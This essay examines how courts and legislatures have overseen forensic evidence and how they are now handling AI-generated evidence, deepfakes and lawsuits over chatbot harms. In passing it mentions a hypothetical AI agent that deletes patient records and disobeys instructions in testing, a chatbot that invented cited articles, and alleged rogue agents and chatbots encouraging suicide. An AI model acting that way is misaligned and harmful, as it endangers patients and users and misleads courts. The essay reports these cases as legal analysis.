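DNA evidence had a different history in the same courts. When prosecutors began using it in the late 1980s, its promoters presented it as infallible. In 1987 somebody stabbed Vilma Ponce and her two-year-old daughter to death in the Bronx. Detectives found a spot of blood on the watch of a neighbor, José Castro. A private company, Lifecodes, reported that the blood matched Ponce's DNA and that about 1 person in 100 million would match by chance. Castro's lawyers, Barry Scheck and Peter Neufeld, recruited scientists to check the company's work, including Eric Lander, who later led PCAST's study.

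At a twelve-week hearing in 1989, defense experts showed that Lifecodes had not followed its own rule for declaring a match and had dismissed two extra bands in the watch sample as contamination. Expert witnesses from both sides then met without the lawyers and agreed in writing that the data could not support the company's conclusion. Judge Gerald Sheindlin, applying the *Frye* test, accepted the underlying science but ruled that Lifecodes had not carried out the tests properly. He allowed prosecutors to use the tests to show that the blood was not Castro's, but not to show that it was Ponce's. Castro later pleaded guilty and admitted that the blood was Ponce's, as Lifecodes had concluded.

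An existing institution performed impressively here. One trial judge, applying a rule from 1923, exposed problems that other courts had missed. But the hearing needed two unusually determined lawyers and several scientists willing to spend weeks on a single murder case, and the ruling did not bind other courts. Lander complained that year that a laboratory had to meet higher standards to diagnose strep throat than to put a defendant on death row.

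Two committees of the National Research Council then took up the questions the hearing had left open. In 1992 the first recommended quality standards for laboratories and a cautious way of calculating the odds of a chance match, because geneticists disagreed about how much DNA patterns differ between ethnic groups. By 1996 researchers had much better data, and the second committee dropped the extra caution.

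Between the two reports, Congress passed the DNA Identification Act of 1994 as part of a large crime bill. It authorized the FBI to run a national index of DNA profiles and told the Bureau's director to appoint an advisory board, partly from National Academy of Sciences nominees, to recommend quality standards. A laboratory could contribute profiles to the index only if it met the standards and its analysts passed outside proficiency tests at least every 180 days. The same conditions applied to federal grants. The FBI's standards took effect in October 1998.

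Congress offered state laboratories money and access to a database that every police force wanted, and set conditions for receiving them. It did not have to issue orders to the laboratories, which it has limited power to do. In 2009, the National Academy committee recommended the same approach for the rest of forensic science.

It is harder to say how much the statute contributed to DNA's success. Scientists had settled most of the dispute before the FBI's standards took effect, and DNA analysis came from a research field much larger than forensics, where many people could spot a bad test. The Act probably did more to spread good practice than to create it, and good practice did not spread everywhere. In Houston, police analysts kept testifying in DNA cases until an outside audit in 2002 led the city to shut down their DNA unit. By then a jury had convicted a teenager, Josiah Sutton, after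 an analyst presented DNA evidence as implicating him when it actually excluded him.

The original evidence also doesn't cover some new uses. PCAST found that examiners' own judgment was not a valid method for interpreting complex mixtures of DNA from several people. It approved software for such mixtures only in limited circumstances, such as when there were three contributors and the smallest share of the DNA was at least 20 percent.

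In 2004, Congress tried a weaker version of oversight by requiring laboratories that received certain federal grants to have an independent body ready to investigate serious misconduct. Garrett and Neufeld report that, according to the Justice Department's inspector general, nobody enforced the requirement and many states ignored it.

### The polygraph outside the courtroom

Courts handled the polygraph, or lie detector, better than any other forensic method, judged by what juries heard. After *Frye*, most judges excluded polygraph results for the rest of the century, with New Mexico as the main exception. Meanwhile, employers outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year, according to an Office of Technology Assessment estimate cited by Aidinoff and Kaiser. The office, which advised Congress on technical questions, reported in 1983 that there was "only limited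 scientific evidence" for the polygraph's validity. A store clerk accused of stealing could lose her job over a test result that most courts would have excluded from her trial.

No evidence rule could have helped the clerk, because nobody was offering the result in court. Congress helped her with the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which bars most private employers from requiring or suggesting a lie detector test and from punishing a worker who refuses one. The Labor Department can seek fines, and workers can sue. The Act exempts federal, state and local governments. It also has exceptions for some security firms and drug companies, and for employers who are investigating a specific theft and have reason to suspect the worker.

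That last exception shows that a legislature may choose not to use a power it has. Government agencies still use the polygraph to screen staff, although a National Academies committee warned in 2003 that it was too inaccurate for the purpose. The committee imagined a group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. The engineer's test in the invented hospital case had the same problem, because agents had made few of the deletions.

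The law also came late. Congress passed it 65 years after *Frye* and five years after its own Office of Technology Assessment had reported on the evidence. Congress closed that office in 1995.

### Facial recognition before the arrest

Police use facial recognition at a stage that judges seldom examine. A detective uploads a still from a security camera, and the software returns a ranked list of similar faces from a database, often of driver's license or arrest photos. An analyst picks a likely candidate. The detective puts that person's picture in a photo lineup for a witness, and if the witness chooses it, asks for an arrest warrant. At trial, prosecutors call the witness and don't mention the software. Because they don't offer the match as evidence, they don't have to prove that it is reliable.

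Facial recognition can also make eyewitnesses less reliable. The software finds the person in the database who looks most like the culprit, and when the culprit isn't in the database, it finds an innocent lookalike. A witness who then picks the lookalike from a lineup seems to confirm the match, but may only be responding to the same resemblance.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family in January 2020 over stolen watches. Facial recognition software had suggested his driver's license photo as a possible match, and a security contractor who had seen only video of the theft then picked him from a lineup. Prosecutors dropped the case. Williams sued, and in a 2024 settlement the city agreed that its officers would no longer make arrests based solely on a facial recognition result, or on a lineup that directly followed one. By early 2025 reporters had found at least eight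 wrongful arrests like his in the United States, most of them of Black people. There may be many more, since defendants often don't learn that police used the software.

Aidinoff and Kaiser cite 2019 test results from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, on nearly 200 facial recognition algorithms. Almost all of them produced more false matches for some groups than for others, and false match rates for West African men could be more than 100 times those for Eastern European men. A few of the most accurate algorithms showed much smaller gaps.

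Courts can sometimes review this stage if a defendant learns of the search. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a robbery defendant details about the software, including its error rates.

Aidinoff and Kaiser write that American police forces can buy these systems "subject to no regulation, standardization, or oversight". That is no longer true everywhere. By the start of 2025 about fifteen states had passed laws limiting police use, including Alabama, Colorado, Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts, Montana, Utah, Vermont, Virginia and Washington. Some of them only forbid arrests based on a match alone. Others go further:

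- Maine bars most government use and allows police searches only for serious crimes.
- Massachusetts generally requires a court order before a search.
- Maryland limits searches to listed crimes and requires prosecutors to tell the defendant about them.
- Washington requires vendors to let outsiders test their software for accuracy and for unfair differences between groups.
- Virginia allows only software that has scored at least 98 percent for true matches in a NIST evaluation.

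Virginia's legislators set a minimum accuracy for the software, which no judge can do under Rule 702. Their choice of number is less convincing. A true-match rate measures how often the software finds a person who is in the database. It does not measure how often the software points to somebody else when the right person is missing, which matters most to a man like Williams. Legislators can get the statistics wrong too, and a bad number in a statute is harder to correct than one in a ruling.

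Congress has passed no law on police use of facial recognition, so in most states the rules are whatever each department adopts.

### The institute Congress did not create

The National Academy committee's main recommendation in 2009 was a new federal agency, the National Institute of Forensic Science. It would have set standards for laboratories and for the wording of expert testimony, managed the accreditation of laboratories and the certification of analysts, and paid for research into error rates. It would also have given states money to move crime laboratories out of police control.

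The committee considered using existing agencies but rejected all of them. The National Science Foundation had few ties to forensic work. NIST was good at setting standards, but its forensic program was small and practitioners would not see it as a leader. It rejected the Justice Department most firmly, because an agency whose job is to win prosecutions has a conflict of interest when it judges the evidence.

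Senator Patrick Leahy introduced forensic reform bills in 2011 and 2014, but neither passed. The work went instead to the Justice Department and NIST, two of the bodies that the committee had ruled out. In 2013 they set up the National Commission on Forensic Science, whose members included scientists, judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers and laboratory directors. NIST also organized expert groups to write technical standards.

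The commission could only advise the attorney general, but its advice had some effect. In 2016 Lynch told the department's experts and prosecutors to stop using the phrase "reasonable degree of scientific certainty", which sounds precise but has no scientific meaning. In April 2017 her successor, Jeff Sessions, let the commission's charter expire and moved the work inside the department. He didn't need a vote of Congress to do this because Congress hadn't created the commission. A statute requires the FBI's DNA standards, so an attorney general can't drop them the same way.

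### Aidinoff and Kaiser's lessons for AI

Aidinoff and Kaiser discuss forensic science alongside nuclear secrecy and the genetic engineering debates of the 1970s. They reject self-policing by experts and conclude that oversight has to include people outside the research community, and that outsiders and specialists should review a technology repeatedly as it changes.

The forensic record strongly supports Aidinoff and Kaiser's distrust of self-policing. Hair examiners and bite-mark dentists trained one another for decades without measuring how often they were wrong. But Aidinoff and Kaiser give too much credit to fingerprint examiners, whose work they compare favorably with facial recognition because it has had decades of expert review, training and standardization. Courts admitted fingerprints for about a century before anyone ran a large study of examiners' errors. The FBI ran one only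 after it had wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Training and standards had made fingerprint examiners more consistent, but nobody knew how accurate they were.

The forensic examples give less support to their case for including the public. That case rests mainly on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where residents, doctors and researchers met twice a week in the fall of 1976 to discuss experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The city council then adopted rules stricter than the federal ones, and the city later became a center of the biotechnology industry. DNA evidence improved without a similar public process. Outside scientists found the errors, defense lawyers forced their disclosure, and the FBI, which was not neutral, issued the standards. Forensic science had lacked people with the knowledge and the motive to find mistakes,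 and they didn't have to be members of the public. AI has many more outside researchers capable of finding mistakes than bite-mark analysis ever did, but they can examine a company's most advanced models only as far as the company lets them.

The polygraph partly fits their argument. They describe how it spread through workplaces while courts kept it out, and see the same pattern in facial recognition. But they leave out the 1988 Act, which ended most private use of the polygraph without any commission or continuing review. Congress could write a simple ban because it was dealing with one kind of misuse of one device, which had barely changed in decades. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses and a new version every few months, so the case for repeated review is stronger for AI than for the polygraph.

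## How courts are adapting evidence rules to AI output

The courts that screened voiceprints and hair comparisons now have to decide what AI-related evidence juries may consider. Sometimes the evidence is a program's conclusion, such as a match or a probability, and sometimes it is a recording that one side says AI fabricated. Both kinds of dispute concern evidence, not the safety of AI systems.

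### When an expert uses the tool

Joshua Puloka claimed self-defense when he was tried in Washington State for killing three people outside a bar in 2021. His lawyers offered a bystander's phone video that a video producer had sharpened with a commercial AI program. The prosecution's analyst found that the sharpened version had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original, so the program had generated most of them. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), the trial judge applied the general acceptance test and excluded the sharpened version because forensic video analysts had not accepted the method. Jurors could still watch the original.

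In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a dispute over a family trust in upstate New York, a damages expert had checked his figures with the chatbot Microsoft Copilot but could not remember what he had typed or say what sources it had used. The judge asked Copilot on three court computers what $250,000 invested in a certain fund would have grown to, and got $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. Those answers differ by only about 0.3 percent, which would rarely matter to a verdict. The more serious problem was that the expert could not explain his own check. The judge ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that a court should hold a *Frye* hearing before admitting it.

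In January 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota refused to consider a Stanford professor's declaration in *Kohls v. Ellison*, a case about election deepfakes, because a chatbot had made up two of the articles he cited.

Old law coped well here, and two of the three judges were using *Frye*. But each had a human expert to hold responsible.

### Output without an expert

Rule 702 governs witnesses who testify as experts. Suppose the developer in the invented hospital case buys an AI program that reads server logs. The program prints a report giving a 98 percent probability that an employee, not the developer's agent, deleted the patient records. The developer can put that report before the jury in three ways:

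1. It can call an engineer who relies on the report. Rule 702 applies, and the developer must persuade the judge that the method is more likely than not reliable.
2. It can call the technician who ran the program. She says only that she loaded the logs and printed the result. Since she gives no opinion of her own, Rule 702 does not clearly apply. Under Rule 901(b)(9) the developer must still show that the program "produces an accurate result", but it needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to think so.
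3. It can call nobody and file a written certificate under Rule 902(13), which lets a qualified person vouch on paper for an electronic system.

The conclusion is the same in all three cases, but the developer faces the strict standard only if it calls an expert.

The federal evidence committee, chaired by New York judge Jesse Furman, worries about AI output that reaches court without an expert witness. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a facial recognition result offered by a witness who merely "pressed the button". Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, gave the committee the example of police software that copies everything on a phone. A plain copy may need no expert, but an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns and infers who the owner's associates are is doing an analyst's job. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley,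 pointed out that a judge can currently admit such a conclusion through an ordinary witness without any Rule 702 review.

A cautious judge could still insist on an expert, using the general power to manage a trial. No rule obliges her to.

### Rule 707

The committee has been working on AI since October 2023, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a Texas Law Review essay. It drafted a new Rule 707 rather than add to Rule 702, which had just been amended and covers experts of every kind. Under the draft, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's requirements if the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments".

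The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft for comment. The Justice Department cast the dissenting vote, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Furman stressed that publication created no presumption that the rule would go forward, since the committee hoped to learn from the comments whether it needed a rule.

Of the 59 public comments received on the judiciary's proposed AI evidence rule by the February 2026 deadline, three supported the rule as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The total eventually passed 70, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). The committee held two hearings in January. Overley (2026), in *Attacks Haven't Killed Judiciary's AI Rule, May Strengthen It*, called the opposition at the second hearing the most extensive yet, but thought it was constructive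 enough to improve the rule's chances of adoption.

### Why people opposed it, and who wanted it

The Justice Department would prefer no rule. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said that trial judges can already require experts and that nobody had yet seen a party offer AI conclusions in court without one. She also feared that the rule would cover many ordinary technologies that combine AI with other software. The Department's own prosecutors would often have to comply with the rule.

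Her claim about timing had some support. In January, a witness before the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reported finding no case in which a party offered conclusions from generative AI (software that produces new text, images or sound) without an expert. Owens answered that federal defenders were already seeing AI evidence offered without experts. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also said this was happening, especially in criminal cases.

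These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the witness was looking for generative AI, while the defenders were describing tools such as phone analysis and facial recognition. Published opinions are also a poor place to look for AI evidence. If a defense lawyer doesn't realize that a technician's printout contains an AI inference, the lawyer doesn't object, and the judge has no objection to rule on. The reported cases, such as *Puloka*, mostly come from trials in which both sides could afford experts.

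Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was far too broad, since emails and faxes also come from machines. Others disliked the tie to Rule 702 and wanted standards written for software. Capra, who drafts for the committee, resisted separate standards because an expert who used an AI tool would then have to satisfy two different sets.

The Washington Legal Foundation shared the committee's aim, but its *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Lawyers who read a rule setting conditions for AI output without an expert will learn that they can offer it that way. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this," according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She is right about the law, but the foundation may still be right about how lawyers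 would behave, because few would build a case on a gap in the rules and many more would follow a numbered rule. The committee changed the draft in response.

### The May 2026 redraft

Capra wrote three versions of the new rule. The first required a party to use an expert to satisfy the judge. The third also required an expert at trial, which would have made the rule almost identical to Rule 702. Members preferred the second, under which a party "ordinarily" needs an expert to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced the evidence. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The redraft also requires reasonable notice to the other side. It drops the exemption for simple instruments but does not cover facts that judges may already accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps.

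The term "artificial intelligence" replaces "machine-generated" and takes its definition from a 2020 statute. It covers a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives set by humans. Read literally, this includes devices as simple as a thermostat. The rule's scope is limited mainly by its other condition, that a human would need to be an expert to give the same conclusion.

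The draft commentary tells judges what to examine:

- whether the training data represent the people involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- whether the system's records allow someone to reproduce or audit the result
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether the opponent can get access to it too

In the hospital case, the developer would have to explain what kinds of deletions the log-reading program was trained on. If those were only deletions by people and older agents, the 98 percent figure would mean little. The hospital's experts could ask for a copy to test.

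The committee was stricter about systems that nobody can explain. It wrote that in most such cases the judge should find that the offering party has not shown reliability, but that the party may overcome this with an expert's account of the training and validation studies showing a low error rate. Since nobody can fully explain how a large neural network reaches a particular answer, most cases would probably depend on whether the party meets this exception. They should, because being able to explain a method does not make it reliable. Bite-mark dentists could always explain how they reached a match, and they were often wrong. A program that nobody understands, but that independent testers have run on thousands of known cases like the one at hand, gives a jury better evidence.

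A jury can't question the program, though, so opponents would have to challenge its output with data, their own experts or inconsistencies in its answers. The committee suggested that judges warn jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because it came from a machine.

All members agreed that the changes were big enough to require another round of public comment. On May 7, 2026, they decided to first ask technologists and practicing lawyers about the draft at their fall meeting, as suggested by Judge James Dever, who chairs the Standing Committee.

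### Treating AI statements as hearsay

The evidence scholar Jeffrey Bellin has instead proposed treating statements by AI systems as hearsay. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof of what the statement asserts. Courts exclude it unless an exception applies, mainly because the other side can't cross-examine the speaker. The federal definition covers only statements by a person, so a program's output falls outside it. Furman's committee also thought the hearsay rule was a poor fit, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

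The inability to question the speaker can support either side. If it is a reason to exclude a neighbor's remark, it seems to be a reason to exclude a chatbot's too. A hearsay rule would also make exclusion the starting point, and judges know how to apply it. But most of its exceptions suit people. One admits remarks a speaker made while startled, on the theory that the speaker had no time to invent a lie, and it is hard to see how a judge would apply that to a log-reading program. Exceptions based on the speaker's sincerity don't require an error rate, which is the most useful thing to know about a program. Courts would probably need a new exception for well-tested systems, and writing it would raise the same questions as Rule 707.

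A court can question a chatbot in a way that resembles cross-examination, as the *Weber* judge did when he asked Copilot the same question three times. But the version questioned in court may be newer than the one that produced the evidence.

### Deepfakes and draft Rule 901(c)

Rule 707 would cover output that a party admits came from AI, but not deepfakes, which are fabricated images, recordings or documents offered as genuine. For those, courts usually ask whether the item is authentic, meaning that it is what the party offering it says it is. The standard is low, and a witness saying he recognizes the voice on a recording is normally enough to let the jury hear it and decide. A good voice clone would pass easily because the witness would recognize the voice.

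The committee's draft of a new Rule 901(c) would change who has to prove what:

| | Rule 901 now | Draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Party calling the item an AI fake | Can argue the point to the jury | Must first show the judge enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated it |
| Party offering the item | Needs enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine | Same, unless the challenger makes that showing; then must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not genuine |
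| Who decides | The jury, once the low standard is met | The judge first, then the jury if the judge admits it |

The first step keeps lawyers from claiming that every video is a deepfake. In 2023 Tesla's lawyers suggested in a California lawsuit that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes, but the judge did not accept that as a reason to keep Musk from being questioned about them. Scholars use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that liars gain from general doubt about recordings. The committee thinks existing rules can deal with broad arguments that no recording can be trusted. It cites a 2019 appeals court decision upholding a judge who barred a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message.

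The difficulty is how much evidence the first step should require. Shapiro asked how anyone could make the showing if the best fakes are undetectable. Capra suggested looking at circumstances, such as which device a file came from. Furman thought a defendant might succeed just by swearing he was not the man in the video. If a sworn denial is enough, most defendants willing to sign one can force prosecutors to prove that a video is real, and the Department fears it would have to hire experts routinely. If it isn't enough, an innocent person facing a perfect fake may have nothing else to offer. Capra answered that the judge would still have to find the denial sufficient, which leaves each judge to decide when a denial is enough.

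Courts without the new rule have ruled differently on possible deepfakes. Capra found that a New York appeals court excluded a video because it might be a deepfake. A dissent objected that the majority was making parties prove every video genuine. A federal court in Virginia did the opposite, holding that a witness's testimony was enough despite a credible challenge. Draft Rule 901(c) would change both results. In another case, a man accused of sexual assault said the video of it was fake, and the court left the question to the jury. Courts split in a similar way over voiceprints.

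Some judges have caught fakes on their own. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California judge noticed that a supposed witness in a video barely moved her face and repeated the same expressions. She concluded that the video was a deepfake and dismissed the whole case. The ruling is good evidence that judges have strong enough powers to punish fakes, but it is weak evidence that they can detect them, since it shows only one judge spotting a clumsy fake.

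The Federal Judicial Center surveyed every federal trial judge about deepfakes. Of the 931 who replied, about 45 percent of the total, only 15 had dealt with a deepfake challenge. Among the rest, 82 percent said they would want some initial showing before looking into a claim of fabrication, and a narrow majority favored amending the rules. The committee took the low number of challenges as a reason to wait, but the survey missed any fakes that went unchallenged. One judge described a defendant who had pleaded guilty to obstructing justice by fabricating audiovisual evidence, which a grand jury had evidently believed when it indicted another person.

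Some members doubted that AI forgeries differ from older ones, which judges have long handled, and noted that offering forged evidence is a crime. Furman thought deepfakes differ because they are very easy to make, very hard to detect, and unusually persuasive when a jury can see or hear them. The committee's federal defender wanted the draft published at once, but the committee kept it in reserve in case the problem grew and sent it to the same fall meeting as Rule 707.

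### Ontario's version

Ontario's civil rules committee has been working on the same two problems. Its AI subcommittee, under Justice Peter Lauwers of the Ontario Court of Appeal, published proposals in July 2025 and later revised them heavily. The new version has gone to the province's attorney general, and Lauwers expected the text in November 2026, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026).

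When a party acknowledges that its evidence comes from AI, an Ontario judge could require the party to identify the system, its training data, and its inputs and prompts, and to provide proof that it is valid and reliable. The revised rules also give priority to bias. The subcommittee had noted in its minutes that bias can be very hard to detect, but the Law Commission of Ontario replied that this was no reason to leave bias out of the rules.

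Disclosing prompts is a difficult issue because they can reveal a lawyer's strategy, but they can also determine the AI system's answer. Lauwers gives the example of a lawyer who asks an AI system to compare an employee's lack of productivity, rather than productivity, with that of colleagues. Ontario would not force lawyers to disclose prompts, but a judge could exclude evidence from a party that kept them secret. The text of the American redraft has no equivalent.

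Ontario goes further than the American draft by presuming unacknowledged AI evidence inadmissible. The presumption applies once a judge has found that the material is undisclosed AI output, which is the hard part with a deepfake. It might be more useful against a video sharpened like Puloka's, if a party offered one without disclosing the change.

*Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reports that the council, which oversees federally appointed judges, also issued checklists on October 20, 2026 for evaluating digital evidence, including suspected deepfakes. American judges can consult the Reference Manual's new AI chapter, and the National Center for State Courts has helped produce short bench cards with questions to ask about AI evidence, according to Thomson Reuters. Guidance takes much less time to produce than a rule and can explain to judges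 how AI systems learn and fail. But it can't raise the standard of proof for AI output offered without an expert, and it can be withdrawn as easily as the Manual's climate chapter was.

### Dates

The committee scheduled its symposium for October 15, 2026, in Boston. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* framed the question beforehand as whether the two rules were necessary and, if so, how to make them workable. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported afterward that officials were "inching toward mothballing the prominent project" amid worries about burdens on litigators and about how to define AI.

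Even if the committee revives both drafts, they would take years to become rules. If the committee had approved the published text of Rule 707 in May 2026, the rule could have taken effect on December 1, 2027. After the decision to wait, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version more than three years away. On the normal schedule, the redraft could take effect on December 1, 2029, more than six years after the committee took up the subject and seven years after the release of ChatGPT.

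Some of that time improved the draft, since commenters found that the first version covered too much and lacked a notice requirement. Dever told members that deliberation was "a feature and not a bug" of the process. Other delays did not help, as when a lapse in federal funding furloughed court staff in the fall of 2025 and the committee had to hold its November meeting mostly online. Ontario took about fifteen months to go from its first proposals to a revised set sent to the attorney general, and those rules are not in force either.

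Individual judges acted much faster. The *Weber* ruling came in October 2024, less than two years after the first chatbots of the kind at issue reached the public, and *Puloka* came seven months earlier. Neither ruling binds any other court. If a federal defendant faces an AI program's conclusion in 2027 with no expert to cross-examine, his protection will depend on whether his lawyer objects and what his judge requires.

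## Suing over AI harm under existing law

Rules of evidence matter only after someone harmed by an AI system sues, and the suit has to rest on a kind of claim that courts already recognize, most often negligence, a defective product or consumer deception. Courts then make rules for AI by deciding whether existing legal terms such as "product", "agent" or "deceptive" cover the system and what its makers did.

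The court's first chance to decide the suit usually comes early, when the defendant moves to dismiss it. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* calls this motion "basically a legal 'So what?'" because the defendant argues that the plaintiff has no claim even if every allegation is true. If the judge denies the motion, the suit moves to discovery, where each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. Discovery may be the most valuable stage in AI suits, since developers otherwise keep most of their test results and internal messages private. Challenges to the plaintiff's experts come after discovery.

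A trial judge's ruling binds other courts only if someone appeals and a court above them adopts it in a published decision. Most suits settle long before that.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Suppose a hospital patient had a severe reaction to a drug because an AI agent had deleted the record of her allergy. To win a negligence suit against the agent's developer, she must show that the developer owed her a duty of reasonable care and breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that the developer could have foreseen harm of that kind. There is no settled standard for how much testing an agent needs, so her experts would probably compare the developer's practices with those of its competitors. She would have a strong case if the developer's own tests had shown the agent disobeying instructions in one of fifty sessions and the developer had sold it to hospitals without a safeguard.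 She might lose if nobody had seen such a failure before.

Foreseeability is even harder to prove when a user commits a crime. A woman sued OpenAI in Florida over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

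Under a doctrine called negligence per se, a court can treat a defendant's violation of a safety statute as carelessness in itself. Plaintiffs used this doctrine in four of eight ChatGPT suits that they asked a California court to handle together, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). A new AI safety statute could therefore make ordinary negligence suits easier to win, even if it never mentions lawsuits.

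In a strict product liability claim, the patient would have to show that the agent was defective and that the defect injured her, but she would not have to prove carelessness. A product can be defective because its design is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, or because its maker did not warn of a danger. The developer would probably argue that it sells a service, to which strict liability generally doesn't apply. It might also argue that no ordinary customer expects an AI agent to be right every time.

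A consumer deception claim avoids most of the science. The plaintiff has to show that the company said something likely to mislead ordinary customers about a point that mattered to them. Private plaintiffs usually must also show a loss, which state attorneys general usually need not do. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight states filed coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Florida had sued in June. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. They cite its unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, the age ratings it claimed for its app, and its own admissions about rogue agents. Iowa added a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

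Suits under deception law could force a developer to be honest about safety. But that law punishes false promises rather than danger, so a developer that promised little would face less legal risk.

The hospital itself might have the weakest position. Courts generally don't let a business buyer recover purely financial losses through negligence or product liability, so the hospital would have to rely on its contract, which the developer probably wrote.

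### Two suits over teenagers' deaths

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Character.AI's app lets people chat with artificial characters. The defendants argued that the Constitution's protection of free speech barred the suit. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway ruled that they had not shown this at such an early stage of the case, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025). She also let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

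The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, described the ruling more broadly, as a holding that a chatbot's output is not protected speech. That overstates the ruling, because Conway left the defendants room to raise the issue again. Before they had to, the parties told the court on January 7, 2026, that they had agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the suit. No jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to the boy's death. No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, so no other judge has to follow it.

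In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes strict liability and negligence claims, each for defective design and failure to warn, and a claim under California's unfair competition law. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

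OpenAI's main defense is that ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, quoted by ThePrint, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

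Causation would be difficult for any court to decide. The judges in the Bendectin cases had studies of 130,000 patients, but Raine's parents will need experts who can say what one teenager would have done without ChatGPT. A judge will have to decide whether a jury may hear that testimony.

The court has barely begun on these questions. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request to coordinate the ChatGPT suits, according to the order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). He did not rule on whether OpenAI was liable. By July there were about two dozen suits, plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, and the litigation could last years, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over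 Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 suits on December 1.

Coordinating cases saves effort but doesn't guarantee that courts will reach the same answer. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a separate suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths, because the state cases would not resolve all of its claims. The nine attorneys general are also suing in nine state courts.

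### A suit over hiring software

Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software helps employers screen job applicants, for discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer. The judge in California accepted that Workday could plausibly be the employers' "agent", a term already in the discrimination statutes, because employers had given it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. According to the law firm Akin Gump, she relied heavily on how much the software decided by itself. If other courts agree, a company that automates a legally regulated decision may take on the legal duties that come with it.

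In May 2025 the judge let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join the age claim. The main question is whether the software has a disparate impact on them, meaning that it rejects them at a higher rate, even if nobody intended it. Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that a month earlier, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department and the federal agency that handles job discrimination to stop enforcing civil rights law on that theory. The order did not stop Mobley, because Congress had given workers their own right to sue.

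Workday argued in January 2026 that job applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination statute. Two federal appeals courts had said so, HR Dive reports, though a judge in Mobley's district had held the opposite in 2017. On March 6 the judge in Mobley's case ruled on Workday's motion to dismiss parts of the suit. Bussing summed up the order's effect as "not much, carry on". No court has yet decided whether the software disadvantages older applicants.

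### What 559 opinions cover

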